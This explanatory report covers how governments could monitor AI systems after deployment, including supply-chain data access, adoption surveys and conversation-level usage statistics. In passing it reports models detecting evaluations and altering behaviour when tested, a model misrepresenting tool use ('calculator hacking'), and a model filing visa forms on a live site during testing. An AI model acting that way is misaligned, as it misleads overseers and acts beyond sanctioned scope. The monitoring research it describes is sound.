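# Post-deployment monitoring of AI systems: what governments can collect on model integration, application use and incidents

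## What post-deployment monitoring is and who holds the information

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and analysing information about an AI system once it is in real use. The information may concern one system, such as how often it fails and what its users ask of it, or the spread of many systems through an economy and the resulting harm. Companies do some of this monitoring to keep their products running and to catch abuse. Governments have their own reasons to want the information, because courts, hospitals and employers now use general-purpose language models. Public bodies usually have no way to find out which models those institutions use, for what tasks and with what results.

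Post-deployment monitoring is older than modern AI. The US Food and Drug Administration tracks the effects of medicines across the population once they are on sale, an example Stein and Dunlop (2024) give in *Safe beyond sale*, an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Software companies have also long monitored their programs in operation. The older software tools cover only a small part of the monitoring that advanced AI systems need, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). That report, AI 800-4, comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

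### Why tests before release cannot do the job

Developers test their models before release with fixed question sets, simulated tasks and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. These tests catch many problems, but they only sample a model's behaviour, because a language model often gives different outputs to the same input. They also leave out most of what happens once people start using the model.

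*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study, shows how much a model's performance depends on the people using it. Its 1,298 participants tried to identify the underlying condition and choose a course of action in ten medical scenarios. Some had help from a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used any source they liked. On their own, the models correctly identified conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Neither standard medical benchmarks nor tests with simulated patients predicted this. All three models are old, and people may do better with newer ones. The researchers recommend more testing with human users before release, which would narrow the gap between test results and real use but would not reveal who ends up using a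 product or for what. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

Other firms also attach components to a model after its developer has tested it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that changing only the format of a test can shift measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points, and that tests of a bare model mischaracterise one that will later work as an AI agent, pursuing a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser. Neumann and Singh (2026) give a hypothetical example in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. An employee tells a company's mental health chatbot "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate AI service classifies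 the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a matching crisis response, turning a passing complaint into a formal report. Testing the language model alone would not have revealed the mistake, because it came from the information the other components supplied.

Models can also tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from both and asked which was which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each closed-source family the newest scored highest. A model that can spot a test need not behave differently in it, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some frontier systems have adjusted their behaviour when they recognised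 an evaluation.

The best case that pre-release tests could become good predictors of behaviour in real use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) first confirmed that conventional tests are easy to tell apart from real use. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of conventional test transcripts as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The researchers then simulated deployment by taking real conversations with an existing model, cutting each one off after a user's message, and having the unreleased model write the next reply. Graders counted the misbehaviour in these replies. Among behaviours whose real frequency later changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

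That is a real advance, but it has limits. The team expected GPT-5.4 to engage in "calculator hacking" (using the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search) 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations. The actual rate was 35.2, so they had underestimated it 21-fold, which they attributed mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. They also note that a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. The method also relies on post-deployment data, which only developers have. When the team substituted WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. This kind of forecast therefore requires records from deployed systems, and more records afterwards to check whether it was right.

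### What each actor in the supply chain can see

Who holds those records depends on how a product reaches its users. The AI supply chain begins with the model developer, which trains the model. A model host runs it on servers and answers requests to it, and an application developer builds the product around it. The deployer is an organisation, such as an employer or a hospital, that uses the product in its own work. Individual users come next, followed by people who are affected by the system's results but may never use it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) adds intermediaries that process data, adapt models or monitor them for others, which the big cloud companies often do too. Each of these actors generally sees only what it manages, as Neumann and Singh observe, and typically none sees the whole chain.

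*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes several ways companies divide these roles. ChatGPT is the simplest case. OpenAI develops the model, hosts it (perhaps on rented servers) and sells the application, so a regulator could request the model version, the volume of traffic and the conversations from one company. OpenAI still cannot see what a user does with an answer after copying it into an email or a court filing. The user's employer may see even less, since staff can use personal accounts for work, a problem that came up in Rao and colleagues' research.

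Monitoring is harder when separate companies develop, host and apply a model. Mistral, a French developer, trained Mistral Large, Microsoft hosts it on its Azure cloud service, and other firms can build it into their products. Those firms receive what their users type. Microsoft's servers process the same text, but business customers expect their cloud provider not to inspect or use it, and a host may limit itself to anonymised processing for safety and commercial purposes. Mistral could learn very little about how its model is used. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Rao and colleagues quote, states that a developer does not know how its model is being used unless a deployer monitors use, or hears about it from customers, and passes the information on, which contracts can forbid.

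Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so the host may be a firm or an individual. If an application developer runs such a model on servers rented from Amazon or Google, the developer is the host and holds the records, and a government can still identify it. If thousands of individuals run the model on their own machines, the hosts are small and scattered, and Stein and colleagues expected that collecting data from them at scale would be difficult.

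In 2024 they described private hosting as something that could happen "in theory", but it is now a common concern. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. No host would have had logs of that activity to hand over. Open weights also don't make the rest of a product transparent. Neumann and Singh note that an auditor can inspect the model and still be unable to see the instructions and filters that an application developer has added around it.

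### Three kinds of data, and a tool that screens job applications

Stein and colleagues divide post-deployment information into three kinds. Integration data covers which products, companies, sectors and regions have adopted a model and how heavily they use it; model hosts usually hold this data. Usage data covers what people or agents do with an application, and the application developer usually holds it. Incident data covers harms, near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) and misuse. Stein and colleagues think outside observation is usually a better source for incident data, with which they group broader effects on society, such as changes in employment or inequality. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the same division and finds that company disclosure is limited and practice is largely voluntary and fragmented.

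The three are easiest to tell apart in a single case. Recruiters already use language models to screen CVs, and in March 2024 Leon Yin, Davey Alba and Leonardo Nicoletti reported racial bias in tests of OpenAI's GPT as a recruiting tool. Suppose a software firm builds a screening product on a model that a cloud company hosts, and sells the product to employers.

The cloud company knows the software firm as a customer and can count its requests. If it records its customers' sectors, it can tell that recruitment firms send a lot of traffic to this model and that several rival products depend on it. A bias in the model would then affect the same applicant at several employers. But the cloud company cannot tell from the number of requests whether the products summarise CVs for a human reader or reject people outright.

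The software firm's logs can show how many CVs its product scored, what instructions it was given, and perhaps whether applicants with certain names scored lower. Stein and colleagues class the purpose of a request as usage data for this reason, with CV screening as one of their examples. They suggest such data might reveal that a few systems do much of the screening across many companies. The logs end with the score, and the employer's files show whether a recruiter followed it and who got the job.

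Incident data comes from people who notice a problem, such as a rejected applicant who complains or a personnel officer who sees something odd before the letters go out. It can show harm directly, but only if somebody notices the harm, and applicants who do not know that software read their CVs have little reason to suspect it. Interpreting the number of complaints also requires knowing how many applications the product screened, because forty complaints from a thousand applications is a far higher rate than forty from ten million. The software firm has that total, but the applicant's lawyer probably does not.

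### The narrower scope of NIST AI 800-4

Rao and colleagues define the subject differently. They cover only an AI system and the components that interact with it directly, leaving out adoption, economic trends and indicators of social change. They propose six categories of monitoring, each with a question, and practitioners reported particular difficulties in each category.

| Category | Question | A reported difficulty |
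|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Few reliable correct answers to check outputs against |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | Little insight into who the users are |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour by the system |
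| Compliance | Does it follow rules and directives? | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Following the effects of open-weight models |

For the CV tool, these categories would cover whether its scores stay accurate, whether recruiters understand them and whether the product complies with employment law, but not how many employers have bought it. The last category is partly an exception to this narrow scope, but NIST defines it as measuring properties *of the system* that have wide effects downstream. A national survey of hiring would therefore fall outside it, whereas Stein and colleagues would want that survey and would compare it with the software firm's logs. NIST's list may well be more useful to a company looking after its own product, but a ministry that wants to know how AI is affecting the labour market needs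 Stein and colleagues' wider list.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside experts and one with 157 attendees from cloud companies, deployers, independent evaluators and universities. It also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and following citations to find the rest. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into categories and challenges. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the papers, which gave more attention to security. Based on this difference, the center suggested that researchers have neglected how people and AI systems interact.

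These are the views of informed people, taken from notes rather than recordings, and they do not show how common any problem is. The review includes papers only up to June 2025. It is also not independent of the three-part scheme, because the search began from a few "seed" papers that included both of Stein's, and Merlin Stein reviewed a draft. Agreement between the review and the scheme is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

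Rao and colleagues call the ecosystem for sharing information "immature". Participants did not know what to report up the supply chain and what to report down it, or where to report strange model behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Existing incident databases each apply their own criteria and depend heavily on news coverage. Participants also complained that much of the relevant information is proprietary and that nobody has much incentive to report incidents. One participant asked, "Who should do monitoring?", which the NIST report includes among its open questions.

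### The case for a government role

Stein and colleagues want governments to take an active part in monitoring and to encourage others to do it. Their argument begins with the weaknesses of those who monitor now. AI companies have the best data and already screen some of it for misuse, but they have little incentive to publish what they find. Civil society organisations and academics have exposed many failures and built the first incident databases, but they have small budgets, work mostly from public sources, and cannot force companies to share their logs.

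Events in 2026 have mostly borne this out. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the public learned of that year's incidents with AI agents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, government evaluators and the companies that the agents had breached. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes companies as still deciding how, when and what to report. During testing, one of Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government, and disclosed it publicly in October (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

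Stein and colleagues contrast this with what a government can do. It can require reports by law. It can also act as a neutral party to which rival companies might disclose information they would not share with each other. Reports protect nobody without follow-up, and a government has the money and authority to spread a lesson across the industry or order a safeguard.

Legal authority is the strongest of these. Neutrality is less certain than the argument assumes, because governments are also customers, and Stein and Dunlop list them among the high-stakes deployers that should share information themselves. The same essay warns that government scanning of people's conversations with AI would limit political freedom, which is a good reason to prefer aggregate figures to chat logs wherever they are sufficient. Confidentiality also carries risks. In other industries, conflicts between commercial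 interests and public safety have followed when governments promised companies complete secrecy for monitoring data. Acting on findings requires staff who know what to ask for and can interpret the answer, and Rao and colleagues cite research that finds many federal agencies lack sufficient capacity to oversee algorithms.

Even a well-staffed regulator with full legal powers needs someone it can ask for information. It can ask OpenAI about OpenAI's own models. When Microsoft hosts Mistral's model for a third company's product, each company holds part of the information, so the regulator has to ask all three. When a model runs on a private computer, there may be no one to ask. Matias and Zhang therefore argue for independent incident reporting, which does not rely on the developer knowing that something has gone wrong.

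## Integration data: where models are built in and how much they are used

When a model has an identifiable host, a government can ask that company how much the model is used and by whom. Stein and colleagues list the figures it might request: the number of users, total inference volume (the model's workload, counted in requests or in tokens, which are pieces of text), volume by industry, volume by region, and minutes of downtime. These are all totals, so a host can supply them without handing over anyone's conversations, but each can mislead a reader who does not know how the company counted.

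### Users and inference volume

An application developer can count its active accounts each month. A host that sells access to other firms can count only its business customers, one of which may have a million users. The number of accounts also differs from the number of people, because one person may have both a work and a private account, and a team may share a login. Adding up the totals of several products makes the double counting worse.

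User numbers help a government decide which products to study first, and some laws base duties on them. Stein and colleagues concede that user numbers are a coarse measure and that a survey may be enough. For example, *42 % der 16- bis 74-Jährigen in Deutschland nutzen 2026 generative KI-Tools*, a December 2026 release from Germany's statistical office, Destatis, reports that 42% of people aged 16 to 74 in Germany use generative AI tools, ten percentage points more than a year earlier. Such a survey counts each person once, however many products they use, but it cannot measure how heavily they use them.

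Hosts measure how much each model is used, because they usually bill by the token, but the total is hard to interpret. "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps, need more computing power for each answer (Financial Stability Board, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, 2025). If the CV-screening firm from the previous section switches to one, and each CV takes 5,000 tokens instead of 1,000, its token count rises fivefold with no change in the number of applicants. Counting requests avoids this problem, but an AI agent may send hundreds of requests to finish one task. Developers also split text into tokens in different ways, so token counts from different hosts are not quite comparable. A government that wants to compare hosts should probably ask for both requests and tokens, broken down by model.

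With those precautions, governments can use volume to see which models are spreading fastest and to estimate their energy use. They can also divide the number of incidents by volume to get an incident rate.

### Industry and region

A host could sort its usage volume by its customers' industry codes, the standard categories that statistical offices use. A regulator could then see whether hospitals or power companies rely heavily on one model. Stein and Dunlop suggest that the EU could label a model as posing systemic risk under its AI Act if critical industries use it extensively.

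The industry code belongs to whoever pays the host, so if a hospital buys a note-taking product from a software firm, the host records the traffic under software. This makes hospitals appear to use less AI than they do, and software firms more. Surveys avoid this error because the hospital answers for itself. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* summarises the Bureau's data for early May 2026, when 39.7% of businesses in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with 19.8% nationally. To break down volume by sector in the same way, a regulator would have to ask the software firm as well as the host.

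Stein and colleagues want data on usage volume by region so that governments can compare local economic outcomes with local AI use, but this data has a similar flaw. A host may know a customer's billing address, the data centre that handled a request and the network address that sent it, but any of these may be in a different place from the user. For example, AI use by a bank with branches all over Germany might be recorded as heavy use in Frankfurt.

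One weakness of surveys is that they get few responses in small areas. The Census Bureau publishes results for states and the 25 largest metropolitan areas (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). Even so, the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* used national rates for its breakdowns of adoption by industry and firm size.

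### Minutes of downtime

Hosts monitor their own availability, so they can report how many minutes each month a model was unavailable. A government might use this figure to decide whether an essential service needs a fallback. Stein and colleagues note that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority already tracks uptime at payment companies such as Visa.

Total minutes of downtime are an incomplete measure of disruption. A service that is available 99.9% of the time can still be down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and an outage of that length matters less on a Sunday night than on a Monday morning. Services also slow down or reject some requests without failing completely, so the regulator has to define an outage. Counting failed requests would deal with both problems better than counting minutes.

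Stein and colleagues raise the objection that competition already pushes hosts to keep downtime low, and that their contracts often specify it. But a contract compensates the host's customer, not the customer's patients or clients. A single customer also can't tell whether its competitors would lose service at the same time. Outages can also reveal dependence on a product that would be hard to guess from its user numbers. The Financial Stability Board cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which found robust associations between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, the variance of returns and bid-ask spreads in financial markets.

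### Why surveys and company records disagree

Most of what governments know about adoption comes from surveys of businesses. The largest American one is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers about 1.2 million businesses and produces results every two weeks. Since November 2025, the bureau has asked whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions" during the previous two weeks. The share answering yes stayed between 17% and 20% from December to early May, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It reached 21.7% in July, according to an analysis by the office company WeWork that appeared in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*.

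The German rate is much higher. In 2026, 37% of firms with at least ten employees used AI, up from 26% in 2025 (Destatis, *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). The rate was 73% among large firms and 33% among small ones (Retail-News, *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen in Deutschland nutzt inzwischen KI*, 2026). Destatis runs the German part of an EU-wide survey in which 20% of firms reported using AI in 2025, ranging from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement*, 2025).

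German firms appear to be far ahead of American ones in AI use at least partly because the surveys ask different questions. The EU survey asks whether firms use any of eight specific technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation, for any purpose. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". About 21% of AI-using firms in the EU use it in production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). When the Census Bureau changed its wording, the American rate rose from about 10% to 17% almost immediately.

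The change in wording does not explain the whole difference. The St. Louis Fed economists had projected from the European pattern that about 34% of American firms used AI for any purpose in early 2025, twice the share that the reworded question later found. Leaving out firms with fewer than ten employees does little to close this gap. The economists suspect that a list of technologies reminds people of uses they would overlook when answering a single general question. Two special supplements to the American survey, with questions closer to the European ones, found higher rates.

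Measured adoption also depends on whether firms are weighted by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of American firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. A government concerned about small businesses falling behind needs the first figure, while one that wants to know how many people work for a company that uses AI needs the second.

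Company records do not depend on how a survey question is worded. Ramp, which sells payment cards and expense software to businesses, calculates adoption from what its customers buy. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) put the January adoption rate at 46.6% and argued that the official figures had been implausibly low. The rewording partly vindicated Ramp, but its customers are not a random sample of American firms. Payment records also omit free tools and AI built into other software, and they include subscriptions that nobody uses.

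| Source | What was counted | Period | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | US firms, any business function | July 2026 | 21.7% |
| US Census Bureau | The same, weighted by employment | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 32% |
| Ramp | Businesses in its spending data | January 2026 | 46.6% |
| Destatis | German firms with 10 or more employees | 2026 | 37% |
| Ifo Institute | German firms | June 2026 | 54.4% |
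| Bitkom | German firms | September 2026 | 57% |

The last two rows come from The Munich Eye's *More Than Half of German Businesses Now Employ Artificial Intelligence*, which reports on a survey by the economic research institute Ifo, and from Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026). The figure from Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, is 20 points above that of Destatis. This gap is larger than the 11-point rise in the Destatis figure over a year, so comparing one organisation's 2025 figure with another's 2026 figure can show a sharp rise or fall that did not happen.

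Asking the same question over time may be more useful to a regulator than perfecting its wording. A Census economist told Ramp that changing the wording meant starting again and losing the ability to track growth from 2023 to 2025. If part of the sample kept answering the old question for a while, statisticians could link the two series.

Surveys can also collect plans, which sales records don't contain. According to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that TechInformed describes, just over 20% of American businesses expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. The forecasts from 2023 had been too optimistic.

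Host records measure the amount of use more exactly than surveys or card payments do. But each host's records cover only its own customers, so calculating the share of firms that use AI requires matching customer lists across hosts and comparing them with a register of all firms.

### The Financial Stability Board's indicators for banks and insurers

The EU survey leaves out some of the sectors that regulators worry about most. It did not cover finance, public administration, education or health, according to the industry codes in its 2024 method notes, which EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* reproduces. Financial supervisors have begun to fill the gap for their sector. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most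 respondents collected data on AI adoption, usually by survey. Fewer than half did so every year, and none did so more often.

In October 2025 the board proposed indicators that these authorities could use. To measure adoption directly, they would keep inventories of AI uses, sorted by financial activity, type of AI and importance to the business, and track the share of institutions using AI by size, use and model. Where that is too difficult, they could use proxies such as AI patents, job advertisements and technology spending. These are easier to collect but may be poor measures of current use, since a bank can, for example, patent a trading method it never deploys.

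To track dependence on suppliers, the board also suggests measuring how many critical services depend on a single AI provider or a group of closely connected ones, how many systemically important institutions rely on outside AI for critical operations, and how long it would take to switch providers. It also proposes counting the institutions that use each widely used model, because firms with the same model may make the same trades at the same time. The board acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence so far that this has affected markets.

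The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority already collect some of this information. Their 2024 survey found that outside suppliers provided 33% of AI uses in UK finance, up from 17% in 2022. The three most commonly named model providers accounted for 44% of mentions, up from 18%. Because this figure is a share of mentions, a bank running one small trial counts as much as a bank running its whole call centre on the same model. Regulators would need to measure volume to distinguish the two.

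### Concentration by host and by model

Volume figures let a regulator calculate how concentrated a sector's AI supply is. The usual method is to square each supplier's percentage share and add the results. The total is 10,000 for a single supplier and 100 for a hundred suppliers with equal shares.

Suppose three hosts carry 60%, 25% and 15% of the AI traffic from a country's hospitals. The squares of these shares add up to 4,450 (3,600 + 625 + 225). If the 60% and 15% hosts run the same model and the third host runs a different one, the shares by model are 75% and 25%, and their squares add up to 6,250 (5,625 + 625). Dividing each sum by 10,000 gives the chance that two requests picked at random depend on the same supplier, which is 44.5% by host and 62.5% by model. A regulator who asks only about hosts would expect the worst single failure to affect 60% of the traffic, but a fault in the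 shared model would affect 75%.

The host figure is still the right one for a power cut or a cyberattack on one company's servers, but it can overstate the danger of a shared fault. If the largest host split its traffic equally between two models that nobody else ran, and the other hosts each ran their own, the shares by model would be 30%, 30%, 25% and 15%, and the sum of their squares would be only 2,650. The regulator therefore needs the volume for each combination of host and model, which it can add up by host or by model. It should also ask whose data centres the hosts rent. If all three use the same cloud company, the figure for a failure there is 10,000.

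None of these calculations reflects what the traffic is used for. A model that handles 1% of a hospital's requests but helps dispatch ambulances matters more than one that drafts a third of its newsletters. For this reason, the Financial Stability Board wants registers of critical services alongside market shares, although it found that authorities mostly rely on institutions to judge which services are critical.

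### What the figures miss

The largest gap in integration data is open-weight models run on private hardware. A bank or hospital can report that it runs a model on its own machines, and one of the Financial Stability Board's indicators, the share of AI applications running off premises, implies the share running on premises. Individuals, however, don't report their use to anyone. Download counts are a poor substitute for reports because one download may serve a whole company or sit unused on a laptop.

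Even a modest amount of unrecorded use can make the regulator's estimate too high or too low. In the hospital example, suppose that unrecorded traffic on private machines equals a fifth of what the three hosts carry. The shared model's true share would be 79% (95 parts in 120) if all of that traffic goes to it, or 62.5% (75 in 120) if it all goes to other models, compared with the regulator's estimate of 75%.

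When staff use personal accounts for work, the host counts their traffic as consumer use, with no industry attached, and the employer may truthfully report that it has not adopted AI. A rough calculation suggests that this is common. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Around the same time, firms that reported using AI accounted for only 32% of employment. If both surveys were accurate and covered the same workforce, at least 9% of workers were using AI at firms that reported none. The true share is unlikely to be zero, but it could be well below 9% because the business survey excludes government staff and the St. Louis Fed economists attribute most of the gap between the worker and firm figures to measurement.

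Reselling also hides use. A clinic may buy appointment software from a firm that buys its chatbot from a start-up. The start-up may reach the model through a reseller that chooses the cheapest host for each request. The clinic may not know that it uses AI, and the host knows only the reseller. A regulator that adds the reseller's volume to the host's counts the same requests twice. Financial supervisors call the companies further up such a chain "nth parties", and the Financial Stability Board ranks them among the hardest things to assess. It suggests asking what share of the software that institutions buy from outside relies on AI, but this works only if the sellers disclose their use of AI.

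### Commercial secrecy

Hosts have an understandable reason to keep these figures private. If a table showed that law firms in one region hardly use AI, competitors could focus their sales efforts there. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that breakdowns by industry and region could expose such gaps. Competition authorities have gained powers to request the information, but Stein and Dunlop found in 2024 that the authorities had used these powers mostly when inspecting particular mergers.

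A government can protect companies by publishing totals rather than company figures. Stein and Dunlop point to the UK's Office for National Statistics, which receives anonymised payment data from card providers and releases it for economic research. But totals offer less protection when they cover few companies. If the office published the combined volume of the three hosts in the hospital example, each host could subtract its own volume and learn its two rivals' combined volume. With only two hosts, each would learn the other's volume. Publishing later, or in broader categories, reduces the harm.

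Keeping all the data confidential would have drawbacks too. Independent researchers could not check the regulator's estimate of concentration or use the volumes to turn incident counts into rates, and a hospital choosing a supplier could not find out that most other hospitals already depend on the same model. Secrecy also protects the companies that are already ahead. Stein and colleagues suggest that limited publication might encourage useful competition, since it could reveal groups of customers whom nobody is serving. A sensible compromise would be to give the regulator detailed figures for each host and model, and to publish delayed totals by sector, along with a warning whenever one model carries most of a critical sector's traffic.

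## Usage data: what people do with AI applications

A regulator needs information from hospital staff's conversations with AI to find out whether they use it to draft newsletters or to check drug doses. The application developer usually holds these conversations. People can't read millions of conversations, and many users would object to having theirs read. Some large developers therefore analyze the conversations with language models and publish only totals.

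### How Clio turns conversations into statistics

An early and well-documented example is Clio, a system Anthropic built to study how people use its assistant, Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain how it works in *Clio*.

For their main results, the researchers first took a random sample of one million conversations with Claude's free and Pro versions from eight days in October 2024. Each conversation had the same chance of selection, regardless of length. To compare languages, they instead sampled individual replies at random and used the conversations containing them, which made long conversations more likely to be selected.

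A small, cheap model then read each conversation and answered set questions about it, such as what the user wanted done. It was instructed to use at most two sentences and leave out all proper nouns, including names and places. The model therefore removed personal details in the same step as it labelled the conversation, and the later stages worked from its summaries.

Software converted each summary into 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings had similar numbers, and then grouped summaries whose numbers were close. A larger model read some of the summaries in each group, and some from just outside it, and wrote a title and description for the group. It then arranged the groups under broader headings. For example, a request for a caption to a video about small-business marketing went into a group on social media captions, under the broader heading of digital marketing.

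Clio discards any group with too few accounts or too few conversations. A model then checks the remaining descriptions and deletes any group whose description contains private information. Analysts see only the groups that remain, which Anthropic can publish as totals. In the October sample, web and mobile app development made up over 10% of conversations, while writing, research and education each accounted for between 6% and 10%. Processing 100,000 conversations costs an estimated $48.81, so computing costs would be a weak reason for a company to refuse a request for such statistics.

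### How accurate and how private the results are

Tamkin and colleagues compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of them accurate. The most common fault in the summaries was leaving out some requests from a long conversation. They also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there.

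To test the whole process, the team had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics, and Clio put 94% of them under the right one. On a second set about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute part of the fall to the test itself, because Claude did not readily write harmful conversations and some of the topics overlapped. Even so, the labels may be least reliable on harmful topics, where a regulator would most want to use them. Claude wrote the test conversations, summarised them and sorted them, so the test would not have caught a misunderstanding common to all three steps.

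To test Clio's privacy protections, a model rated a sample of 5,000 conversations at successive stages of processing. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. This fell to about 1.5% after summarization, and to zero in the final group descriptions. However, *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes a way to extract private information from the output of systems like Clio. The earlier test measured accidental leaks, and a system can pass such a test but still be vulnerable to someone deliberately trying to extract private information.

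### The Anthropic Economic Index

Anthropic now publishes regular statistics on Claude use in its Economic Index. The January 2026 edition introduced five fixed measures: the complexity of the task, the skill involved, the purpose (work, education or personal), Claude's autonomy and whether Claude succeeded. Anthropic obtains them by having Claude answer the same questions about every conversation. The March edition used a sample of one million conversations from 5 to 12 February, according to PPC Land.

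In the latest edition, from June, Anthropic (2026) replaced these one-week samples with continuous sampling. This matters because people use Claude differently at different times. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A sample from that week alone would have greatly overstated how often people ask Claude about tax.

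The June edition also sorts conversations by what Claude produced, using more than 30 categories. Explanations were the most common (17%), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). The type of output often doesn't show the purpose, since 44% of the conversations that produced a plan or strategy were for work and 49% were personal. Anthropic acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because Claude increasingly works as an agent, and tracking that use requires records of actions as well as words.

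### OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT

In September 2025, OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use, carried out with a Harvard economist, and a summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*. The study covered 1.5 million conversations from the Free, Plus and Pro plans between May 2024 and June 2025, according to Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*. A model labelled each message using lists of categories that the researchers had drawn up and validated. The labels recorded whether the message was for paid work, what it was about, and whether the user was asking, getting something done or expressing something. No human read the messages. The team used a secure computing facility to relate the labels to grouped data on education and employment.

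Clio forms its groups from the conversations, so it can reveal a use that nobody expected. OpenAI's fixed lists of categories make it easier to compare one year with another, but an unexpected use is counted under the nearest category and goes unnoticed.

The three largest categories of ChatGPT use were practical guidance (28.3%), writing (28.1%) and seeking information (21.3%), according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to 73% (Library Learning Space, 2025).

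OpenAI has followed the study with a data series called Signals. The October 2026 release lets researchers download figures on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries (OpenAI, *ChatGPT's expanding world of work*, 2026). *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, and that coding help has fallen to 4.6%. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that about one message in five seeks information, but that this share has grown less than earlier data had shown. A regulator relying on such a trend would need to know what had changed between the two sets of figures.

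These figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's, partly because OpenAI counts messages and Anthropic counts conversations. Suppose someone asks for a recipe in one message, then starts a new conversation and sends 39 messages about a computer program. Programming is half of that person's use by conversation, but 97.5% by message.

The larger problem is that Signals covers only individual plans, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) states. When an employer buys ChatGPT for its staff, the statistics no longer include their work messages. Suppose that 53 of 100 messages are personal and 47 concern work, and that 20 of the work messages move to a company account. Personal messages then make up 66% of the remaining 80, although nobody is using ChatGPT for anything different. Such moves may account for part of the reported rise to 73%.

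Clio's published results also left out business customers. The June Economic Index includes traffic from customers whose software connects directly to Anthropic's models, but not from those who reach Claude through another host. So none of these statistics would fully cover a product like the CV-screening tool described earlier, though such products are a main reason for a regulator to want usage data.

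### Logs that users donate

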